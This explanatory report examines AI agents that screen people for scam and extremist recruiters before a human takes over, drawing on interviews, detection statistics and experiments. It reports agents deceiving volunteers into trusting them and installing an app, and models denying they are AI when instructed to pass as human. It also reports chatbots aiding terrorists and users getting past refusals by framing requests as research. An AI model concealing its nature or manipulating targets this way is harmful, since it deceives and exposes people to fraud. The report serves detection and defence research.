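# Detecting AI agents that screen people for recruiters before a human takes over

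## How a staged recruitment funnel works and who sees each part

In a staged recruitment funnel, recruiters contact many people, drop most of them step by step, and put the most effort into the few who remain. Fraud rings run such funnels on an industrial scale, above all for romance and investment scams. Intelligence services looking for informants can work the same way, and possibly extremist groups can too. Until a few years ago, a person had to hold every conversation. Now an AI agent, a program built on a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT, can open the conversations and pick out the people who respond well, so that a human recruiter deals only with those. The companies whose services carry the messages and the companies whose models write them might notice, but what they can notice depends heavily on which part of the funnel they see.

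A first-stage agent is an AI system that contacts people, screens them and routes them to a human. The deployer builds the agent and decides what it does, usually as a customer of a model provider, the company that runs the underlying model and sells access to it. The deployer steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the people talking to the agent do not see. A platform is the service where the conversation takes place, such as a social network, game or messaging app.

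### From the first message to the closing request

A funnel begins with contact and receptivity screening, in which the screener judges from a person's replies whether they are worth further effort. The fullest account of what screeners look for comes from romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people who had worked in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Operators there look for people who have money, which a job or lifestyle tends to reveal, and who are easy to manipulate. They favour targets who are lonely, eager to connect, quick to reply and not very sceptical. They stop messaging people who rarely answer, keep voicing doubts, have little money or never warm up.

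Money matters because these are frauds. An intelligence service would care more about a person's skills or access to information. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research notes that a good target for one attack may be useless for another. In his examples, a senior officer of a large company suits industrial espionage, while many very rich people are poor prospects for a thief who can't get at their money.

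The next stage is building trust, which in a romance scam can take weeks or months of daily messages. Building a person's trust in order to exploit them is called grooming, though the word on its own usually means the sexual grooming of children online, which is also the subject of most research on detecting grooming.

The last stage is the closing request, when a human asks for the investment, the documents or the meeting. The handoff is the point where the conversation passes from the AI agent to this human, often on another app. It can happen before or after the trust-building. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers do the screening and trust-building, and senior staff take over to get the money. Other rings move people to a new contact much sooner. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a job scam in which scammers texted British phone numbers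 to direct people to WhatsApp, then sent those who responded there to a "mentor" on Telegram.

OpenAI divides scams into a ping (cold contact), a zing (stirring up emotion) and a sting (taking the money). Gressel and colleagues divide them into Hook, Line and Sinker. Neither scheme makes screening a separate stage. This is a gap, because screening is the part an AI agent can most easily take over and the part that looks most like small talk.

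### Why recruiters screen at all

The standard explanation comes from Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Security engineers have long complained that false alarms ruin their detectors, and Herley observed that attackers have the same problem. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes hours of somebody's time. The scammer's false positive is a person who writes back for two weeks and then sees through the story, so that those hours are wasted. The absurd tale of West African millions drives such people away at the start. A more believable email would draw more replies and probably more victims, but would still earn less.

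The algebra is short. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay in the end, *G* the net gain from one of them, and *C* the cost of working on somebody who never pays. Working on everybody makes a profit only if *d* × *G* is larger than (1 − *d*) × *C*, or, rearranged, if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If one person in a hundred is a real prospect, approaching everyone is profitable only when the gain from each real prospect exceeds 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Otherwise the scammer has to select targets, and will leave out some real prospects. In Herley's example, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer, given one real prospect and one hopeless one, ranks them correctly 90% of the time. When a tenth of the population are real prospects, the scammer makes the most profit by pursuing about 82% of them. When only a hundredth are, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in prospects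 therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

In an example with invented numbers, a ring contacts 10,000 people, 600 reply, screening leaves 40 for the human recruiter, and the recruiter wins over 5. Each person who reaches the recruiter takes up $100 of the recruiter's time, and each recruit brings in $2,000. If the recruiter had talked to all 600, 8 would have said yes. A screening conversation costs $5 with a paid worker and 5 cents with an AI agent. A blander opening message would draw 3,000 replies, and screening would pass 80 of those people to the recruiter, who would win over 10.

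| Screening (all figures invented) | Replies | Cost of screening | Cost of recruiter | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | $0 | $60,000 | $16,000 | −$44,000 |
| Paid workers | 600 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 | +$3,000 |
| AI agent | 600 | $30 | $4,000 | $10,000 | +$5,970 |
| Paid workers, blander opening | 3,000 | $15,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | −$3,000 |
| AI agent, blander opening | 3,000 | $150 | $8,000 | $20,000 | +$11,850 |

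By Herley's formula, the recruiter breaks even when 5% of the people they talk to will join. The share who will join is 1.3% among everyone who replied and 12.5% among those left after screening.

Cheap AI conversation saves the ring wages, but its larger effect is to make the bland opening, which lost money with paid workers, the most profitable one. This makes detection harder, because a bland opening is harder to recognise than an outlandish one. Herley notes that an attacker with no costs should attack everyone, as spammers do. The ring still has to screen people, though, because only the AI's share of the work has become nearly free, and the recruiter still costs $100 per person. So the ring talks to far more people, most of whom will never be asked for anything, and still passes only a few to the recruiter.

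Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan predicted much of this in *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), an essay on Schneier's security blog. They argued that the labour of persuasion had always limited scams more than any shortage of replies had, and that language models would supply that labour. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which ten models played the seller in a marketplace scam. The buyers were also models, and generating both sides cost $18.12, or about a cent and a half per conversation. The chats were short, and buyers who paid typically did so by the third turn. Five cents therefore looks reasonable for a brief screening chat but is probably too little for a month of courtship. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues, in interviews that ended in 2025, that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

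Recruiters also screen because some of the people who reply are scambaiters, who pose as victims to draw out the bank accounts and crypto wallets that a ring uses. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a scammer who updates a belief about the other party with each reply and moves to the next stage only when confident enough. A scammer who drops a real victim by mistake loses one payment, while one who trusts a baiter can expose an account that the ring then has to replace. The model describes incentives and is little evidence of how often real rings behave this way, but it gives a reason to expect the most incriminating details to come out last, often after the conversation has moved elsewhere.

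### Who sees which part

Who can read each stage depends largely on encryption. *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems* defines end-to-end encryption as a system in which the sender's device encrypts a message and the recipient's device decrypts it, so that nobody in between, including the platform, can read it. The table assumes that the first-stage agent runs on a provider's model and that the conversation moves to another app at the handoff.

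| Party | Contact and screening | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First platform | The account, how many strangers it writes to, and the messages unless encryption hides them | Nothing |
| Messaging app without end-to-end encryption | Nothing | Accounts and messages, including the request |
| Messaging app with end-to-end encryption | Nothing | Accounts and the timing of messages; the text only if a user reports it |
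| Model provider | The system prompt and both sides of each chat | Nothing, unless the human also uses the model |
| Deployer | Everything | Everything, if the recruiter works for the same ring |
| Target | Their own chat, without the system prompt or the other people contacted | Their own chat, the request and the loss |

The deployer sees the whole funnel, and everyone else sees only part of it. When the deployer is a fraud ring, it has no wish to share what it sees. According to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025), these rings deliberately move a person from app to app so that each service has "only a limited view" of the scam.

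The model provider typically sees the screening but not the harm. It has a friendly chat in which the agent asks about somebody's work and evenings, perhaps followed by a link to Telegram, and it mostly has to guess whether anyone lost money afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cautions that its main evidence of a scam's impact was what the scammers themselves had typed in. The company running the last app, if it can read the messages at all, sees a request for money from somebody the target already trusts. It doesn't see the hundreds of abandoned chats that would show that the request came at the end of a funnel.

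Model providers can sometimes see the late stages too, because human recruiters also use language models, often to translate. In the "Wrong Number" case, ChatGPT produced the opening text message and translated later exchanges with the recruits, but the routine introductions in between apparently came from elsewhere, so OpenAI did not see them.

What the apps can read also changes with company policy. Meta's Instagram dropped end-to-end encryption in May 2026, as Gioino (2026) had reported it would in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, and can now read direct messages. Few users had ever turned the encryption on, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, still encrypts by default, and the company can read messages there only when a user reports them, as 9to5Mac explained in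 2021. *Outside Looking In* (2021), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, includes user reports and metadata analysis (who writes to whom, and when) among the ways to find abuse on encrypted services. On Messenger, Meta (2026) now warns people when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, and asks whether they want to send recent messages for an AI review. Reports and warnings work only if the target acts on them, and by the time of the closing request the target may well trust the recruiter more than the warning.

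### Lawful funnels look the same

Staged funnels that select for responsiveness have many legitimate uses. A software company writes to thousands of strangers, asks those who answer about their budget, and passes the promising ones to a salesperson. Recruitment agencies do the same with job candidates. A charity works out which small donors have the means and the attachment to leave it something in a will, and a member of staff calls them. Political canvassers mark each voter as a supporter, an opponent or undecided, and the campaign sends someone back to the undecided voters. Even questions about loneliness have an innocent use in charities that find company for isolated old people.

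None of this is illegal in itself, because the law generally allows sorting people by how they respond. Rules on unsolicited calls, personal data and discrimination in hiring govern how it is done. Fraud requires deception for gain, and recruitment for espionage or terrorism is a crime because of what the recruit is wanted for, but the early messages may show neither the deception nor the purpose. OpenAI's investigators compared the workflow of one romance scam, Operation Date Bait, to "cold-outreach sales programs". The phishing researcher Fred Heiding has written that the only real difference between sophisticated phishing and marketing "can be the intention", and that measures against phishing might restrict marketing too much for AI companies to want them.

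Squire's experiment shows that a scam may leave little to detect. The seller's system prompt never mentions a scam. It describes free patio furniture, a $70 delivery fee payable in advance and a preference for delivery over pickup. An honest but pushy seller could use nearly the same text. The fraud is that the furniture never arrives, which happens outside the conversation. One of the models took the money after deciding in its private reasoning that this wasn't a scam because "I do intend to deliver".

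### Four ways to count a detector's mistakes

Because so many innocent conversations resemble criminal ones, a detector will flag some of them, and the important question is how many. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector examines 10,000 conversations, 50 of which belong to a criminal funnel.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal funnel | 40 | 10 | 50 |
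| Innocent | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the detector catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 199 of 9,950, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real: 40 of 239, or about 17%.
- **Base rate** is how common real cases are among everything the detector examines: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.

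Even with a false positive rate of 2%, five out of six flagged conversations are innocent, because innocent conversations far outnumber real cases. If real cases were ten times rarer, only about 2% of the conversations the same detector flagged would be real, and on a large platform real cases may be rarer still.

The recruiter's screen in the earlier example is no better, with a precision of 12.5%, since only 5 of the 40 people it passed on joined. The ring can tolerate this because each mistake costs it $100 of a recruiter's time. But when a platform wrongly acts on a flag, it shuts out a salesperson, a charity worker, or somebody who was just being friendly.

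## Interviews and field reports on screening by AI

Outsiders rarely see a ring's records, so most of what they know about how recruiters screen people, and whether AI now does any of the screening, comes from people who took part. For fraud, the main source is Gressel and colleagues' interviews with former insiders of the scam compounds in Southeast Asia. There is much less evidence on extremist groups, and most of it concerns other uses of AI.

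### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to run scams. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team found people through charities, survivor networks and its own contacts in the field, and the victims through a Chinese support group. It interviewed only those who were physically safe and well enough to talk. To protect them, the interviewers did not record the conversations but took notes during and just after each one, with an interpreter when needed.

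The researchers then sorted the notes by theme. Two of them coded the same subset separately, and their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two coders therefore read the notes in the same way, though the accounts in the notes could still be inaccurate.

A Malaysian trafficking victim who had worked in Myawaddy, Myanmar, said that workers had to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience in the first few conversations. "The team" then decided whether to continue, and the workers labelled the contact accordingly. A new friend might ask any of these questions except the one about investing. The ring's staff made the decision outside the chat, so a platform that read every message would see some friendly questions and then, in most cases, no further messages.

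Workers seem to have applied the criteria loosely. They gave persistent doubt as one reason for dropping someone, yet one of the five victims described refusing to invest for a long time and saying clearly that it looked risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and successfully persuaded the victim to help manage his account instead. Perhaps the ring had already spent too much time on this person to let go, or perhaps the victim's other traits outweighed the doubts.

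Once a target trusts the worker, the worker has to pass the target on to senior staff. Gressel and colleagues attribute this account to all 145 insiders in the body of their paper, but they give the number as 127 in the appendix. The lower number is safer to use and is still 88% of the insiders. Some of the other 18 may never have dealt with targets, for example if they were smugglers or money launderers.

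Workers often hand over the account itself. One worker said that once a relationship felt fairly stable, "I transfer the account to another team." Another said that a manager "took over the account" when the victim agreed to invest. The target keeps writing to the same name and may not notice the change. The move to another app comes much earlier. Workers steer promising people to an encrypted service soon after first contact, giving privacy as the reason, and the same junior worker continues the conversation there until senior staff step in weeks later. A platform that treated an invitation to another app as a sign of a new recruiter taking over would therefore be wrong about these compounds.

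Gressel and colleagues also estimate that 87% of the labour goes into the early stages, and in their abstract they apply that figure to scam labour in general. It comes from a single division in Myanmar with about 300 people. They pieced together its structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched, and staffing data that the division's personnel staff confirmed. That works out at roughly 260 people on contact, screening and trust-building, and 40 on everything else, including the closing request, money laundering and the computers.

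This is careful work, but it covers only one division. The same team counted more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, and another interviewee described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12. The 87% also combines screening with weeks of courtship, so we can't tell from it how many of the 260 were mainly screening. That number would matter most for judging what a first-stage agent could replace.

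### What the workers used AI for

The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024 and asked them of 34 insiders in interviews that ran into 2025. All 34 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in rough drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages they didn't speak, and had the model draft replies from the victim's side of the chat. One, who said they spoke no English at all, told the researchers, "It is all ChatGPT now".

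Thirty of the 34 said they reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. This suggests that at least some rings choose a model partly based on who might read what they type, and they were evidently less worried about OpenAI.

None of this amounts to a first-stage agent, because a person opened the conversation and copied text back and forth, and the team decided whom to keep. OpenAI would probably have seen an ordinary user account asking for help with affectionate messages, sometimes with the other person's replies included. It would not have seen a system prompt describing the scheme or an instruction to judge whether the target was worth pursuing. Many people use ChatGPT to write to someone they like in a language they speak badly, and nearly all of them are innocent.

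Automation in the stricter sense was at the pilot stage. Gressel and colleagues class a practice as "emerging" when fewer than 35% of the 34 people described it, which means 11 at most. They include models that produced varied opening messages, shared collections of prompts that had worked before, and small trials in which one worker used a model to keep several chats going at once. The trials come closest to an AI agent, but a worker was still involved in the chats.

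One remark in the appendix describes a machine passing people to a human. An insider recalled that bots sent the greetings and "real people took over when they replied." The bots screened people only by whether they replied, because a human took over before there was anything else to judge. The remark is undated, and the insider didn't mention what the bots ran on, so they could have been simple scripts.

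No interviewee reported full automation of the trust-building stage, let alone of a whole scam. Insiders attributed this to the low cost of trafficked labour. The models' ability was probably not the obstacle, since the same team found in a separate experiment that volunteers trusted a model more than they trusted trained human partners.

Cost is also an obstacle that can disappear quickly. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as prices fall and as police raids make it riskier to keep many workers in one building. They say they saw automation of the early stages growing during their last year of interviews. They expect people to keep making the closing request, because it is short and decisive and insiders described it as too important to delegate. If they are right, an AI agent will handle the start of the funnel and a human will handle the end. However, their interviews stopped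 in 2025 and models have since become much more capable, so some rings may already work this way.

### What the interviews would miss

People who have spent months sending scam messages know what the playbook told workers to look for, when workers gave up on a target and which programs they had open. Their testimony is better than message logs on these points, because a log doesn't record why a scammer stopped writing. But workers knew little beyond their own part. The one who transferred accounts to another team didn't know how that team got the money. People who have committed fraud under threat also have reasons to stress the threat, though this seems unlikely to distort what they say about translation. An AI specialist, whose job hardly makes them a neutral judge, told the researchers in November 2024 that language models made the scripts "more convincing".

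The sampling is a bigger problem. The researchers found their interviewees largely through organisations and networks that help people who have left the compounds, and a ring that has replaced its workers with software leaves almost nobody to interview. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten rings operate in a region. Nine employ 300 workers each, and the tenth runs on AI agents and employs 10 people. If researchers interview 34 workers picked at random from all ten rings, the chance that they reach anyone from the automated ring is about 12%, even though it makes up a tenth of the rings and might be holding more conversations than the other nine together.

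The interviewees weren't a random sample, and people from the same compound will tend to describe the same tools, so the 34 interviews contain less information than 34 independent observations would. None of the interviewees reported full automation, which is still good evidence that the big compounds had not generally automated by 2025. It is little evidence about small rings elsewhere, which never had hundreds of trafficked workers as a cheap alternative to automation.

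Interviews with scammers also can't show how well a detector would perform, because they include no innocent conversations for comparison. A platform can use the workers' list of questions to learn how they screen people, but it would have to measure for itself how many ordinary users ask a stranger about work, family and hobbies in the first few days. That number is presumably very large.

### Extremist groups: a forecast and some simple bots

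As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an extremist group using an AI agent to screen recruits, but the idea has been around for several years. Mantello, Ho and Podoletz described a "friending bot" in *Automating Extremism* (2023), a handbook chapter. According to Grabina's summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the bot would pick out social media users whose profiles an algorithm rated as having a "high likelihood of being radicalized". It would match them in small groups and help them start talking over secure channels, and some might then receive a private introduction to a recruiter.

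That is a staged recruitment funnel with a handoff at the end. Unlike the scam compounds, it screens people more by their profiles than by their replies, so much of the sorting would happen before a platform had any conversation to read.

The existing bots that Grabina describes are tamer. One is Sergeant Star, a chatbot that the US military put on its recruitment website after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to cope with the number of visitors. It answered questions about scholarships, length of training and careers. Researchers whom Grabina cites thought that quick, upbeat answers from a bot made applicants keener to enlist and less suspicious than they would be with a real person. This recruitment was lawful, and visitors had come to the website of their own accord. The extremist example is "Harvest of the Soldiers", a weekly video of battlefield statistics sent through the private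 Telegram channels of Islamic State supporters. Everyone was sent the same video, so it did not screen anyone. Grabina sometimes writes as if extremist bots already find susceptible people and connect them to recruiters, but describes the friending bot only as something that "might" happen.

Alrhmoun, Winter and Kertész (2023), in *Automating Terror*, examined what Islamic State supporters' bots did on Telegram, a messaging app with public and private groups where anyone can build a bot. They hand-picked 3,940 public groups and channels that openly backed Islamic State and collected about 1.2 million data points from them between February and September 2021. The bots were easy to recognise because Telegram makes every bot's username end in "bot". The researchers found 106 bots, which had posted 39,211 messages in total.

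These bots published content, moderated discussions and acted as gatekeepers. Alrhmoun and colleagues use "gatekeeper" for bots that let users into a group and share links, and they describe no bot that judged whether a newcomer was promising. The bots ran basic scripts for simple tasks such as deleting messages and blocking spammers, and none used a language model.

The typical bot lasted about a day, and the longest-lived lasted 213 days. Telegram's moderators removed some, and the bots' own administrators shut down others. The network still kept working, and one Urdu-language bot came back half a dozen times under slightly different names. Alrhmoun and colleagues suspect that the bots that lasted longer were doing things less openly supportive of Islamic State than handing out its media. If so, a bot that only made conversation might last even longer.

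The study could hardly have found such a bot, however. It covered public groups, not private chats. It counted only accounts that declared themselves to be bots, and it left out human users' posts for ethical reasons. An AI agent posing as a sympathetic stranger would have registered as an ordinary user and been left out too. The data also end more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The study does establish that Islamic State's supporters were willing to automate the dull work of running a movement as soon as the tools allowed it, and that some of them advertised their services as bot builders.

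There are reasons to expect any extremist recruitment process to end with a human recruiter. Alrhmoun and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that joining a militant movement usually takes some face-to-face contact as well as online encounters. *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the charismatic human recruiter as a key element of radicalisation before generative AI. Its example is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who moved to Syria. A recruiter like him has limited time, as the senior staff of a scam compound do, and would benefit in the same way from an agent that found the promising people first.

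### Chatbots that persuade

Public concern has centred instead on the danger that a chatbot might radicalise people by itself. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* about talking to a chatbot on Character.ai, a service where users create characters for others to chat with. According to ITPro's *Generative AI poses a "major risk" to UK national security*, he found that the chatbot "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State". Hall then made AI the theme of his annual report to Parliament in July 2025. Allen (2025) remarks in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* that the report would otherwise probably have attracted little attention beyond a few security specialists.

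Hall's conversation is limited evidence about recruitment because he was deliberately looking for an extremist chatbot. It is fair to criticize Character.ai for letting a user create such a character and allowing it to generate replies. But the exchange gives no reason to think that Islamic State had built the chatbot, that the chatbot had won anybody over, or that it passed people to a recruiter.

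The Lowy Institute's *How extremists are manipulating AI chatbots* recounts the more serious case of Jaswant Singh Chail. In 2021 Chail, aged 19, went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had made on the app Replika, and it had encouraged him. But nobody had approached Chail or tested how receptive he was, and no human was waiting to take over.

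The two dangers need different detectors. A filter that looks for praise of terrorism has a decent chance of catching the character that Hall found, but a first-stage agent doesn't need to praise anything. It can ask a young man how his week went and whether his friends understand him, detect that he answers immediately and at length, and leave discussion of ideology to somebody else.

### Former members of Boko Haram

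The closest counterpart in extremism research to the scam-compound interviews is Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement based in Nigeria, published through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Former members seldom talk to outsiders. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the group and says that it still took "a lot of trust building".

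Members of both main factions told her that their group used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The factions consulted the chatbots about weapons, tactics and security, and used them to review attacks afterwards. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders. Specialist units managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, questioned the chatbots and passed advice up the chain of command. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) also mentions propaganda. HSToday's detailed account of the findings doesn't mention recruiting or screening.

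It is hard to say how much to read into that. Juelich asked what AI did for the group's operations, and most of what she heard concerned fighting. The factions also restricted access to the tools so tightly that ordinary fighters generally had to send their questions to commanders or the AI units, so a former fighter might not know everything those units did. The accounts are also early. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, with one former militant able to speak about 2025. An agent that could hold dozens of convincing conversations on its own would have been much harder to build then than it is now.

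The interviews are relevant to whether an extremist group could run a first-stage agent if it wanted one. Interviewees said Boko Haram's factions had trained people, working accounts, a way to pay, and outside experts to ask when they got stuck. When a provider blocked an account, they moved to another. Former members also said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks, and that trained users found ways past the refusals. A screening agent would face fewer refusals, since its deployer would ask only for warm conversation with strangers. Juelich did not try to measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, and she did not test whether the same tactics would get past the latest safeguards.

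The Jamestown Foundation's *Nigerian Militants Increasingly Employ Digital Warfare* makes the broader claim that AI tools are among the things reshaping militant recruitment and propaganda in Nigeria. But it introduces this claim with the Nigerian Army's disruption of a cell that was planning attacks over encrypted messaging apps, which people can do without AI.

### Where researchers have looked

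The most recent review is *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), which Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova published on October 28 for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. They analyse twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from AI chatbots. They count at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, so such plots are no longer rare. But they chose to focus on how attackers prepare and to exclude propaganda. A group that used AI to find recruits would appear in their data only if a plot followed and the plotters themselves had used a chatbot for that plot.

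The other research that ICCT surveys also examines openly extremist material, whether questions, images or forum posts. Researchers have tested whether chatbots will answer questions from would-be terrorists. In one test by Tech Against Terrorism, about a third of 27 models gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. Other researchers have collected AI-made propaganda or tracked the tips that extremists share for getting round a chatbot's restrictions. Screening by friendly conversation would not produce openly extremist material.

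So the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it would be if people had searched for one and failed. Juelich's study suggests that jihadist groups' use of AI can go unnoticed for years. The prevailing view before it was that these groups adopted AI slowly and mostly for propaganda, which researchers can watch online. Her interviewees described training sessions that had begun in 2023, three years before she published. A group that screened recruits in private chats would be at least as hard to see from outside.

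## Experiments on AI agents as trust-builders and on the filters meant to notice them

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do a scam worker's job without the worker and whether it would be detected, which former workers' accounts of using AI can't establish. They had an agent befriend volunteers for a week, asked three models whether they were AI, and ran invented scam conversations through commercial content filters. Other researchers have since tested newer models and built detectors that analyze whole conversations.

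### A week with two partners

The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, and used four of them in a pilot. Of the 32 who entered the main study, 10 dropped out, which left 22 participants (14 women and 8 men) from 12 countries, most with a degree. They believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Nobody told them that one partner was an AI agent.

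Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations platonic. In the early days they discussed food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day the AI's persona had a "sick day", scripted to draw sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh it asked the participant to install that app, a harmless stand-in for the fake investment platforms that real scam rings use.

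Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised earlier days and took over during outages. The rest of the software made the agent look less like a machine by breaking long replies into bursts, adding small typos, delaying answers by minutes and keeping the agent offline at night. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work.

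Afterwards the participants rated each partner on a five-point scale, for example on whether they could talk freely to them or count on them to keep a promise. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007), most clearly on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online communication (p = 0.085), but chance could plausibly explain those differences. Participants also sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages.

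The AI got 46% of the participants to install its app, or about 10 people. The human partners got 18%, or 4 people.

### How far the comparison goes

The gap in installations is weaker evidence than the trust scores. Every participant received both requests, so the statistics depend on how many people agreed to one and refused the other. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If one of those four refused the AI's request, p rises to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The requests also differed, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app under another pretext, and some people may have preferred a productivity app.

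Both percentages are probably higher than they would be among strangers. The partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to think the app was safe. Some participants dropped out for lack of time or interest, so those who stayed were the most willing to keep chatting. Counting the dropouts as refusals lowers the figures to 31% and 12.5%.

Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motivation, so they call the partners' performance a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can do. That is reasonable for the human partners, but their inexperience weakens the claim that the AI did better, because an experienced scammer might have beaten the agent.

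The study's main limitation as evidence about staged recruitment is that it did not include screening. Participants had already agreed to talk every day and received a small payment for finishing the week, so the agent never had to get a reply from a stranger or decide whom to drop. After a long silence, a model did assess whether the participant seemed open to more conversation before the agent sent another message, but this only affected the timing of messages. No published study appears to have tested receptivity screening by having an agent rank strangers after a few exchanges and then checking whether the people it ranked highest were the ones who later said yes.

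The study does show that models from early 2025 could keep up a friendship with educated adults for a week. A few participants had doubts, and one asked a partner outright about using AI but accepted the denial. After learning that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. But hindsight bias doesn't explain why so many were correct, since the probability of at least 20 of 22 guessing right by chance is below 1 in 10,000. The participants had evidently noticed real differences without acting on them. A timely warning might therefore help some targets, though a real target would have no human partner for comparison.

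### Asking the agent whether it is an AI

AI companies generally expect their models to disclose that they are AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times per model. All three used the agent's system prompt, which told them to pass as human. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was an AI.

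Anna Gausen, Sarenne Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested newer models in *RealityTest* (2026). They asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine, then put the most direct of those questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. The system prompts gave each model a role, such as customer service agent or AI companion, but no instructions about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and GPT-5.1 reached 86%, while GPT-4o disclosed only 13% of the time and Google's models were among the lowest. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) had already found that professional roles suppress disclosure, although its generous grading counted a model's description of itself as a neural network.

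The better scores offer little reassurance, because the deployer of a first-stage agent can instruct it to conceal that it is an AI. Adding one sentence with that instruction reduced disclosure by the six best performers to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90% of the time with no assigned role, but under 5% with the instruction. Even without the instruction, models disclosed less in scenarios where the deployer was deceiving the user than in customer service.

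Most people would not ask so plainly anyway. Only 31% of the responses the researchers collected were direct questions about identity, although the task was to find out. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question would offend a real match. Another 18% asked about the persona, for example whether it was married. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had proposed rules for when a model should disclose that it is an AI, and they do not require it to do so when asked a question like "Are you a woman?" That makes sense when someone is knowingly playing a game with a chatbot, but a target who believes in the persona will take the answer at face value.

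Even rare disclosures could reach several people when an agent talks to hundreds. Suppose 600 people reply to an agent and a tenth of them ask directly whether it is an AI. At a disclosure rate of 3%, about two people would learn that it is, and at 27% about 16 would. One of them might report the account, but the report would prove little by itself because many lawful businesses also use AI agents.

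### Asking models to help terrorists

A model could also refuse to do the work. For extremist groups, the closest evidence is a benchmark described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The London-based non-profit gave almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

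None of these figures measures recruitment. The benchmark's first run covered 26 of the 151 uses on the group's list, and the subject-level results that Tech Against Terrorism highlighted were for explosives, edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and firearms. Every prompt was a single question in English, but screening a person takes a conversation.

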